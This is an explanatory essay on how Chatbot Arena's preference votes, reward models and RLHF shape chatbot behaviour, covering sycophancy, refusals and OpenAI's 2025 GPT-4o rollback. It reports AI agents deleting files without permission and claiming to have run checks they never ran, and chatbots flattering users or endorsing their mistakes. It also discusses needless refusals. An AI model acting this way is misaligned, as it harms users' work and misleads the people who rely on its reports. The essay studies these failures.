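Developers can't ask people to vote on every answer a chatbot writes during training, so many train a reward model to stand in for the voters. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the reward model is trained on pairs of answers from past votes and learns to give the winner a higher score. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, but gives each answer its own score instead of giving each chatbot a single strength. Once trained, it can score answers that nobody has voted on.

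Next, the chatbot answers a large set of prompts and the reward model scores each answer. A training algorithm changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original version. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and uses the recorded pairs to make each winning answer more probable relative to the losing one.

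A chatbot can acquire a trait that nobody intended, because the votes don't record voters' reasons. Movva and colleagues found an example in the Community Alignment dataset, where answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggested that sustainability wasn't relevant to what people had asked. Hostility to environmentalism was probably not the main reason, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who wanted to reduce their emissions.

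### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training can push such a preference. In an idealised version of the process, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose a chatbot starts out agreeing with the user half the time and disagreeing the other half, and the reward model has learned from voters who choose the agreeing answer 59% of the time, roughly the figure for the more agreeable answer on Arena. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer then scores about 0.36 higher than the disagreeing one. If β is 1, the trained chatbot will agree 59% of the time, the same share as in the votes. If β is 5, it will agree 86% of the time, and if β is 10, 97%.

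The effect also depends on how often the chatbot originally agreed with the user. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 5 would raise that to just 6%. A chatbot that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes would therefore become only slightly more sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a mistake than to answers that correct it. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

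So the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement scored higher on average, and reduced it where correction scored higher. Training on preferences can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

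These reward models weren't trained only on Arena votes, and models that were could have a weaker or stronger bias towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour an answer that shares it. Arena collects its votes this way. Researchers could test the conjecture by showing old Arena battles to new voters and seeing whether they favour agreement less than the original users did.

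### Reversing 1,000 votes

To test what a model learns about refusing from Arena's votes, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model, built on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on votes from the 100k and 140k releases. They then gave it the safety questions from *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025).

That part of the test has 450 prompts about harmful uses of AI. Each comes with one refusal and three answers that comply, and the reward model passes if it gives the refusal the highest score. Choosing at random would pass 25% of the prompts. The reward model trained on Arena's votes passed 8.9%, or about 40 of the 450.

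A score that far below chance means that the reward model had learned to penalize refusals, and that it did so even on a separate collection of prompts. Many of the Arena votes against refusals may have come from people who wanted crude jokes or lurid fiction, but the reward model also penalized refusals of requests that a chatbot should refuse.

The researchers then reversed votes against refusals, as they had done for the ranking, and retrained the reward model. They started with the battles where their refusal trait was most pronounced. The safety score rose as they reversed more votes, reaching 46.2% after 1,000. Scores on the other parts of the test, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

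The 37% gain that Movva and colleagues report in their abstract is in percentage points, and it made the score about five times as high. Even so, the corrected reward model ranked a harmful answer first on more than half the prompts. The leading reward models that Malik and colleagues tested scored above 90%.

The safety test also can't detect needless refusals, because the right answer to every question is a refusal. A reward model that always scored refusals highest would get 100%, even if it would teach a chatbot to refuse to tell harmless jokes. Movva and colleagues chose which votes to reverse by how strongly the answers showed the trait, without judging each request. They confirmed that strong cases generally involved correct refusals of toxic requests, but the 1,000 may have included some needless refusals. To check whether this did harm, they would need to test whether the corrected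 reward model also favours refusals of innocent requests.

The experiment also didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's test results don't reliably predict how well a chatbot trained with it will perform. The chatbot's performance depends partly on whether it and the reward model come from the same model family. Commercial developers also tend to combine many kinds of data, which could dilute the effect of Arena's votes.

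Reversing votes is easier to defend when training a chatbot than in a public ranking, because the developer has to decide how the chatbot should behave and is not obliged to copy every preference in the data.

### Chatbots trained on Arena votes

Ivison and colleagues trained chatbots on Arena's votes in 2024, and the chatbots became less safe. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on each of 14 sets of preferences. They also trained some copies with a reward model. The table shows the results for Arena's votes and, for comparison, HH-RLHF. Higher scores are better.

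| Training data and method | Safety | Following instructions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Tülu 2) | 91.8 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Arena votes released in 2023, DPO | 67.3 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Arena votes released in 2023, reward model | 79.4 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| Arena votes released in 2024, DPO | 58.1 | 50.7 | 37.7 |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 93.1 | 45.4 | 43.6 |

No other dataset lowered the safety score by more than about two points. Ivison and colleagues took this to suggest that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Later work by Movva and colleagues suggests a narrower explanation, that voters reject refusals and so sometimes choose an unsafe answer. Both could be partly right, because the safety score combines a test for toxic text with a test of how models respond to safe and unsafe requests.

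What a model learns depends on the training method as well as the votes. Training on the 2023 votes reduced safety, but using a reward model halved that reduction and kept most of the gain in following instructions.

The improvement in following instructions didn't have to reduce safety. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates several qualities of each answer separately, raised the instruction-following score to 52.8 and left safety at 91.9. An Arena vote combines every quality into one choice, so a single vote doesn't show whether the winner was safer, clearer or just more willing to help.

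Tülu 2 is an old model, and these results don't show how much safety a current one would lose. But the researchers tested the chatbots directly, a step missing from Movva and colleagues' experiment.

### Does training on Arena data help users or just the score?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment on whether training on Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-style questions. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, training each further on example answers. The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

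The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the source of the disputed 112% gain. Arena was right that a test with an AI judge doesn't show how much a model would gain from human voters. The result is still relevant because, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That makes ArenaHard a good guide to how models in general will do on Arena, though it may be a worse guide for a model trained on very similar prompts. The AI judge could also reward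 style more than people do, as GPT-4 Turbo did slightly in MultiPref. Human voters would probably notice some improvement, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers interpret the results as a sign of overfitting, in which a model improves on material like its training data but not more widely. Their main evidence is that MMLU scores didn't rise, but MMLU is a poor test of whether a chatbot has become more useful in conversation. Ivison and colleagues found that none of their 14 datasets changed MMLU scores by more than about a point, even those that made the model much better at following instructions. The Cohere model's small losses also don't grow with the amount of Arena data, since the copy with 30% did worse than the one with 70%.

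The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of votes. The researchers describe the Arena material as samples from battles and don't say that they kept only the winning answers. Some of the answers probably came from much stronger models than the one they were training, so the small model may have improved by imitating better answers, regardless of which ones voters chose.

The gain is best described as specialisation, which helps users whose requests resemble those on Arena, but many people's requests don't. At the time, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents. An early release of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Researchers could test whether Arena data makes a chatbot more useful in general by having people who don't use Arena try the three copies on their own work and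 compare them without knowing which was which.

A developer can also use Arena data without training on the votes or answers. For example, it could see what people ask about and collect more of its own training material on those subjects. This could raise its score without passing voters' dislike of refusals on to its chatbot.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a developer gives users' immediate reactions more influence. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The feedback came from ChatGPT users and not from Arena votes, so the case is a parallel and not evidence about Arena.

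OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

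Suppose a flattering answer loses one point on the main signal and gains two on user feedback. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2, and training starts to encourage it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the signals.

OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users before the launch. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how they used ChatGPT, and which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons much like Arena battles. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call".

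The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls a rash decision brave and regret the decision a month later, but the thumbs-up remains in the data. Arena's votes have the same limitation, because people usually cast them after a single exchange.

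It is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the thumbs-up data by training the same update without it, but doesn't report doing so.

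### Correcting the feedback

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests looked good. These commitments would reduce the influence of immediate reactions, but OpenAI didn't say how it would measure long-term satisfaction or how much weight it would have.

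Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which leaves the votes alone and changes the score during training:

corrected score = original score − λ × agreement

The penalty applies only when the user's view is false. The researchers set λ just high enough to keep training from making the chatbot agree with false views more often, and they prove that this changes the training result as little as possible. In the earlier example, where agreement scored 0.36 higher, λ would also be 0.36. The chatbot would still agree half the time, as it did before training, because the penalty only prevents an increase in sycophancy.

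Shapira and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with their version of the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among several answers. Using the penalty in training requires software that can detect when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can endorse a claim indirectly, for example by leaving out the evidence against it. If the software misses such cases, training may teach the chatbot to agree indirectly.

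## Do the votes show what people want from an assistant?

Arena's votes are good evidence of what its visitors prefer on the requests they make there, but weaker evidence of what people in general want. Annotators for one dataset favoured refusals of violent and illegal requests, and participants in another disliked both one-sided opinions and refusals to give a view. Arena's visitors also have different preferences, so the model that suits the average voter may be the wrong choice for many of them.

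### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters select themselves, by visiting the site and then deciding to vote, rather than being sampled to represent the public. In *Closing Keynote*, Arena co-founder Chiang (2026) said the site had 10 million visitors a month and had hosted 700 million conversations in total, including those involving images, video and coding. The text ranking used 9.2 million votes in November. Even allowing for votes in the other rankings, most conversations probably end without a vote.

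Fradkin and colleagues point out that users may be more likely to vote when an answer suits their tastes, which could distort the refusal penalty. Suppose one model refuses a request, the other answers it, and a quarter of users prefer the refusal. If those users vote a quarter of the time and the rest vote half the time, the refusal will win 14% of the votes, which is the share Pasch found for ethical refusals. If people who prefer refusals are instead more likely to vote than the rest, the true share of users who prefer them is below 14%.

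Refusals probably look worse in Arena votes because the voters are people who chose to visit the site. Someone whose usual chatbot won't write a lurid story can go to Arena and try the request on two others at once. A head teacher choosing a chatbot for a school may want one that refuses such requests, but is unlikely to go to Arena to vote for one.

Most votes follow a single exchange, which could also exaggerate the penalty for refusing. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets a refusal could explain why she needs to know, and many chatbots would then help. On Arena she already has the other model's answer, so she has little reason to continue. But votes on short conversations don't measure how irritating it is to use an assistant all day and be refused again and again.

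Some users write prompts to test the models rather than to get help. A person checking whether a chatbot will give instructions for a crime may vote for the model that refused because it passed the test, while a person trying to get a chatbot to break its rules will vote for the model that gave in. The public records don't include users' motives, so researchers can't tell which kind of tester has more influence.

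Voters also don't face the consequences of the answers they choose. Someone can vote for a reckless investment tip without investing any money, or for an unkind message without sending it, so compliance looks better at the time of the vote than it might a month later. A refusal does voters little harm either, because there is another answer on the screen. A person with one assistant and a deadline would lose more from the same refusal and might dislike it more than an Arena voter does.

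These influences work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured how large they are. Refusals lose so heavily that these influences are unlikely to reverse the finding that Arena's visitors usually prefer compliance, but they make 14% an unreliable estimate of the share of the public that would prefer a refusal.

### Other people, other preferences

Movva and colleagues applied the same method to several preference datasets, which makes it easier to compare the people whose preferences were recorded. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each trait changed an answer's win rate when both answers were the same length.

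| Dataset | Trait of the answer | How often it occurred | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | 9% | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | 23% | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial subjects | 20% | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | 23% | −8 |
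| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9 |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information in reply to a question about abortion | 4% | +11 |

HH-RLHF's annotators wanted chatbots to refuse violent and illegal requests, but they didn't like caution in general. They marked down deflection as much as help with a crime, and they preferred direct advice to clarifying questions by 7 points. They would therefore have disliked many of the answers from a chatbot that learned only to refuse more.

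PRISM's participants disliked definite opinions, but they also disliked chatbots that wouldn't give one. The last two rows suggest they wanted a chatbot to set out the main arguments on a topic like abortion in a neutral tone, rather than reply that it has no personal views and can't discuss the matter. Both replies avoid taking a side, but the refusal gives the user no useful information.

The three groups disagree more about harmful requests than about evasive answers, which all of them marked down. Findeis and colleagues found that Arena's voters also tended to reject the more avoidant of two answers. The comparison isn't exact, because each dataset's traits come from a separate analysis and "deflects" may cover different behaviour from "avoidant".

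### Why the same behaviour wins in one dataset and loses in another

Part of the reversal comes from what the researchers asked people to do. For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic had workers try to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two, then treated the other answer as the better one. The resulting labels show which answer workers found less harmful, rather than which they would have liked to receive. An Arena user who types the same request has no such instruction and usually wants what they asked for.

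Votes also depend on which answers people can choose from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values, but generated the answers differently. PRISM used 21 language models, set to produce more varied output. Some of those models discussed religion or abortion and others declined, so its votes can be used to measure how people react to a refusal. Community Alignment used a single model, instructed to reflect diverse values. Its answers differed in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice or recommended practical steps, but much less in whether they engaged with the topic at all.

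The same people can appear to hold opposite views depending on which answers they are shown. Suppose everyone in a group prefers a balanced explanation to a one-sided opinion, and a one-sided opinion to a refusal. If researchers show them only explanations and opinions, the opinions always lose, and the group seems to want a chatbot that doesn't give opinions. The opinions always win when the only alternative is a refusal, so the group then seems to want a chatbot that does give them, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

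A vote for a compliant reply over a refusal shows only that the user preferred it to that refusal. Arena's battles pair models from different companies with different rules, so users often choose between a refusal and full compliance. They less often see the reply they might have liked best, such as one that declines to give one dangerous detail but helps with the rest.

Developers often train chatbots on a mixture of such datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that this can teach a model contradictory behavior, because voters in one dataset may reward refusals of unethical requests while voters in another punish refusals. The result then depends partly on how many examples the developer decides to include from each dataset, a decision voters haven't approved.

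### AI judges are kinder to refusals

Many developers have LLMs judge responses because this is faster and cheaper than using people. In a separate 2025 study, Pasch compared Arena's voters with two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than the voters did, but Pasch found no such gap for technical refusals.

That pattern makes it unlikely that the judges just favor short or apologetic answers, since technical refusals are often both. A likelier explanation is that the companies that made the judges also trained them to refuse on ethical grounds. The judges also rate answers to requests they didn't make, so their ratings don't reflect the annoyance of being refused.

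AI judges have other biases that people don't share. According to Arena (2026), they choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. For example, if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time when judging.

A company that replaces voters with an LLM judge would therefore probably get a chatbot that refuses more. That could be better when a user asks for help with a crime, but annoying when they ask for a rude joke. Neither the voters nor the judges had to say whether a refusal was justified, so their disagreement doesn't show which of them is right.

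### Would people switch to a chatbot that refuses less?

Votes record which of two answers a user prefers, but an assistant's users can also leave. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena's data to estimate how refusals affect the choice of provider. It uses a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics for inferring what people value from their choices. In the model, a user first decides whether to make a safe or a risky request, then which chatbot gives the best answer, allowing for the chance that it refuses.

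Researchers found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares than open-source ones. The proprietary models also refused more often, which helped weaker open-source models compete by winning users who made risky requests.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of requests are safe, and users choose the proprietary model over the open-source one for 70% of them. For the other 10%, which are risky, they choose it only 20% of the time because it refuses so often. Its overall share is 65%. If a law made both models refuse the same requests, the open-source model would lose its one advantage, and the proprietary model's share would rise to 70% if people kept making the same requests. Kireyev and Vitorino therefore warn that uniform rules could concentrate the market among proprietary providers.

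The size of the effect depends on how many requests are risky. If 2% were risky instead of 10%, the proprietary model's share would already be 69%, and the uniform rule would add only one percentage point. Arena may attract people with unusual requests, which makes it a doubtful guide to both the share of risky requests and the refusal penalty.

Arena's users also don't choose the two models in a battle or pay for the answers. The market shares are therefore predictions of what people would do if they chose providers the way they choose answers. In practice, refusals can lose nearly every vote and still drive away few customers, because people may keep a chatbot that occasionally refuses if their employer pays for it or it has a record of their past work.

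People who expect a chatbot to refuse a request may stop making it, and the leaderboard then collects no votes on that request. A low number of refusals in the data could therefore mean that chatbots have become more willing to help, or that users have learned what not to ask.

### People want different things

A large minority of users may not share the average preference. Fradkin and colleagues used 115,396 Arena battles to estimate the average effects of length and accuracy, and how much users' tastes vary. They assumed that tastes for each feature follow a bell curve and found the width that best fits the votes.

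Voters tend to penalize tentative hedging, or cautious wording, but users differ in how they respond to it. An average user would choose a tentatively hedged answer over an otherwise identical one about 47% of the time. The estimated spread of preferences across users is three times as large as the average dislike, which implies that roughly 37% of users prefer the hedged version. Emojis help slightly on average, but 46% of users dislike them, an even closer split.

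To test how much such differences matter, the researchers collected ten models' answers to each of 4,916 Arena prompts. They then used their estimates to predict which answers 1,000 simulated users would choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single model for the average user, but for 53% of the simulated users, another model would have been the best single choice.

The differences were often small. Giving each user their own best model beat giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro only 55% of the time. Choosing the best of the ten answers for each prompt and user won 65% of the time, compared with 54% when the choice was based on the prompt alone. Generating ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and choosing the one that suited the user gave about two-thirds of the benefit of the 65% method. These results are predictions from earlier votes, and no new users judged them.

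The study by Fradkin and colleagues suggests why the refusal penalty is hard to interpret, though it didn't measure refusals and so doesn't show how many people would choose a more cautious chatbot. If refusals win one decided vote in seven, perhaps one person in seven usually prefers them, or perhaps everyone prefers them on one request in seven. The first possibility would justify offering a stricter assistant to those who want it, while the second would call for an assistant that is better at recognizing which requests to refuse.

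The same doubt applies to the figures for hedging and emojis, because the analysis treats each battle separately. Tracking individual users across many votes would resolve this doubt.

Differences between groups can also change which model looks best. Khalaf and colleagues considered systems that pick a model at random from a mix for each request, and looked for the mix that no rival could beat on average. Across all of Arena's votes, the best mix was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When they divided the votes into four groups by prompt language and looked for the best guarantee to each group, the result was a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, which a leaderboard with a single winner can't show.

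### Surge AI's case against the votes

All of this assumes that voters read the answers. In an essay attacking the leaderboard, Surge AI claims that random visitors only skim them for two seconds before clicking on their favourite, and that a model can therefore climb by writing longer answers with more bold text and emojis, even if it makes things up. Surge AI sells expert evaluation and training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that volunteers' votes are worthless.

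In one of its two examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake tin is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly said that they differ. The rectangular tin has an area of 117 square inches and the round one about 64, so a recipe for the rectangular tin makes far too much batter for the round one. In the other, voters preferred an answer that placed one of Dorothy's lines at the wrong point in *The Wizard of Oz*.

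Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The meaning of that figure depends on how the reviewers handled ties, which the essay doesn't explain. If they had to pick one of the two answers, 52% is about what chance would produce. If they could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", as Arena's users can, two people voting at random in Arena's usual proportions would disagree about 71% of the time, so 52% would show a fair amount of agreement. Reviewers also disagree with one another, so a fair test would need to report how often two of them gave the same verdict.

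Arena has better evidence that voters read the answers. For the platform's 2024 founding paper, its researchers asked graduate students to judge a sample of battles after checking the facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters between 72% and 83% of the time. But these battles were between GPT-4 Turbo and much weaker models, so the better answer was easier to spot than it would be between two of today's leading models.

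Fradkin and colleagues' results also contradict the strong version of Surge AI's claim. Factual accuracy had a larger effect on votes than any other feature they measured, and the average user almost never chose an answer that scored zero for accuracy. The results offer some support for a weaker version of the claim. An estimated 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, although some of them may appear indifferent only because the AI judge misscored the answers.

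Accuracy also mattered less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win. On a prompt where that tendency was one standard deviation stronger, errors hurt an answer's chances only 58% as much as usual, and a perfect answer's chance of beating one that scored 7 out of 10 fell from 57% to 54%. So favoring presentation does go together with caring less about facts, as Surge AI says, but only on certain kinds of request.

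If careless votes are random, they narrow the gap between two models but don't favor either one. Suppose half of all voters click at random, and the others prefer model A to model B 64% of the time. A will win 57% of the total. Its rating lead shrinks from 100 points to about 49, but A still ranks above B, and more votes will make the order clearer. If the careless half instead click on whichever answer is longer, the wordier model can win no matter how many people vote.

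To counter this, Arena has since 2025 excluded users whose votes look statistically arbitrary, which should catch some random clickers. It also uses style control to correct for length and formatting. Surge AI dismisses such corrections as attempts to get rigorous results from bad data, and it is right that neither measure checks facts. A careful reader who believes a false answer will pass Arena's filter, and style control doesn't penalise a false answer that is short and plain.

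In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as people's preferences. This partly addresses the criticism, but Arena also concedes part of it by making the adjustment, which would be unnecessary if votes already gave accuracy enough weight. Hiring experts would also be only a partial remedy. MultiPref's experts liked long answers nearly as much as its non-experts did, and an expert can judge whether an answer is true without knowing whether the person who asked would have wanted it.

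### Judging an assistant by its work

Arena ranks AI agents, which write code, search the web and edit files for users, without paired votes. According to its account of the method, Arena assigns a model to each session at random and measures what happens. A consistent difference in results is therefore due to the model and not to the kind of person using it.

These sessions are closer to everyday use than battles are. People give the agent whole tasks, correct it as it works and often download the result, so a bad answer sets back their work. In one week in 2026, Arena recorded about 160,000 tasks and more than 50,000 downloads.

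Users' reactions still shape the scores. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combines four measures: whether the agent completes the task, whether users praise it more than they complain, how well it responds to corrections and how reliably it runs commands. When the method first appeared, Arena counted a correction as successful if the user accepted the agent's fix, and unsuccessful if the user rejected it or gave up. That works well when the user is right. But if a user wrongly "corrects" a tax rate, an agent that changes it will probably get credit, while one that explains the mistake may lose a point unless the user is persuaded.

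Praise has a similar weakness. A user may thank an agent for testing a program when the agent never ran the tests, and the thanks will count in its favour.

The Alignment Index measures failures of this kind. At its launch on 8 October 2026, it covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena found that newer generations behaved better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

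The index scores the agent on what it did, which no count of votes can do. People can't object to a false report while they believe it, so their approval at the time is poor evidence of what they would want if they knew the facts. The index also requires less agreement about values than a ranking of refusals would, because few users would say they want an assistant to lie about its work.

The alignment and coding rankings differ somewhat. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best on alignment in October, but its highest-scoring version came 13th for coding on 22 November. Newer models had joined by then, and coding takes skill as well as honesty, so the gap doesn't prove that users reward bad behaviour. But someone who chose an agent by coding rank alone could overlook one of the better-behaved models.

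Deleting files without permission and reporting checks that were never run are wrongs against the user who set the task. A justified refusal more often protects someone else, and may go against what the user wants. A high rank on the Alignment Index therefore doesn't show that a model refuses the right requests.

The agent sessions offer more direct, though limited, evidence about disagreement. Arena found that agents sometimes push back against users, but usually only sound firm and give way under further pressure, which it calls "bluster". If agents seldom keep disagreeing, users seldom find out whether the agent was right to, and even a million sessions will contain little evidence of how people feel about an assistant that politely holds its position.
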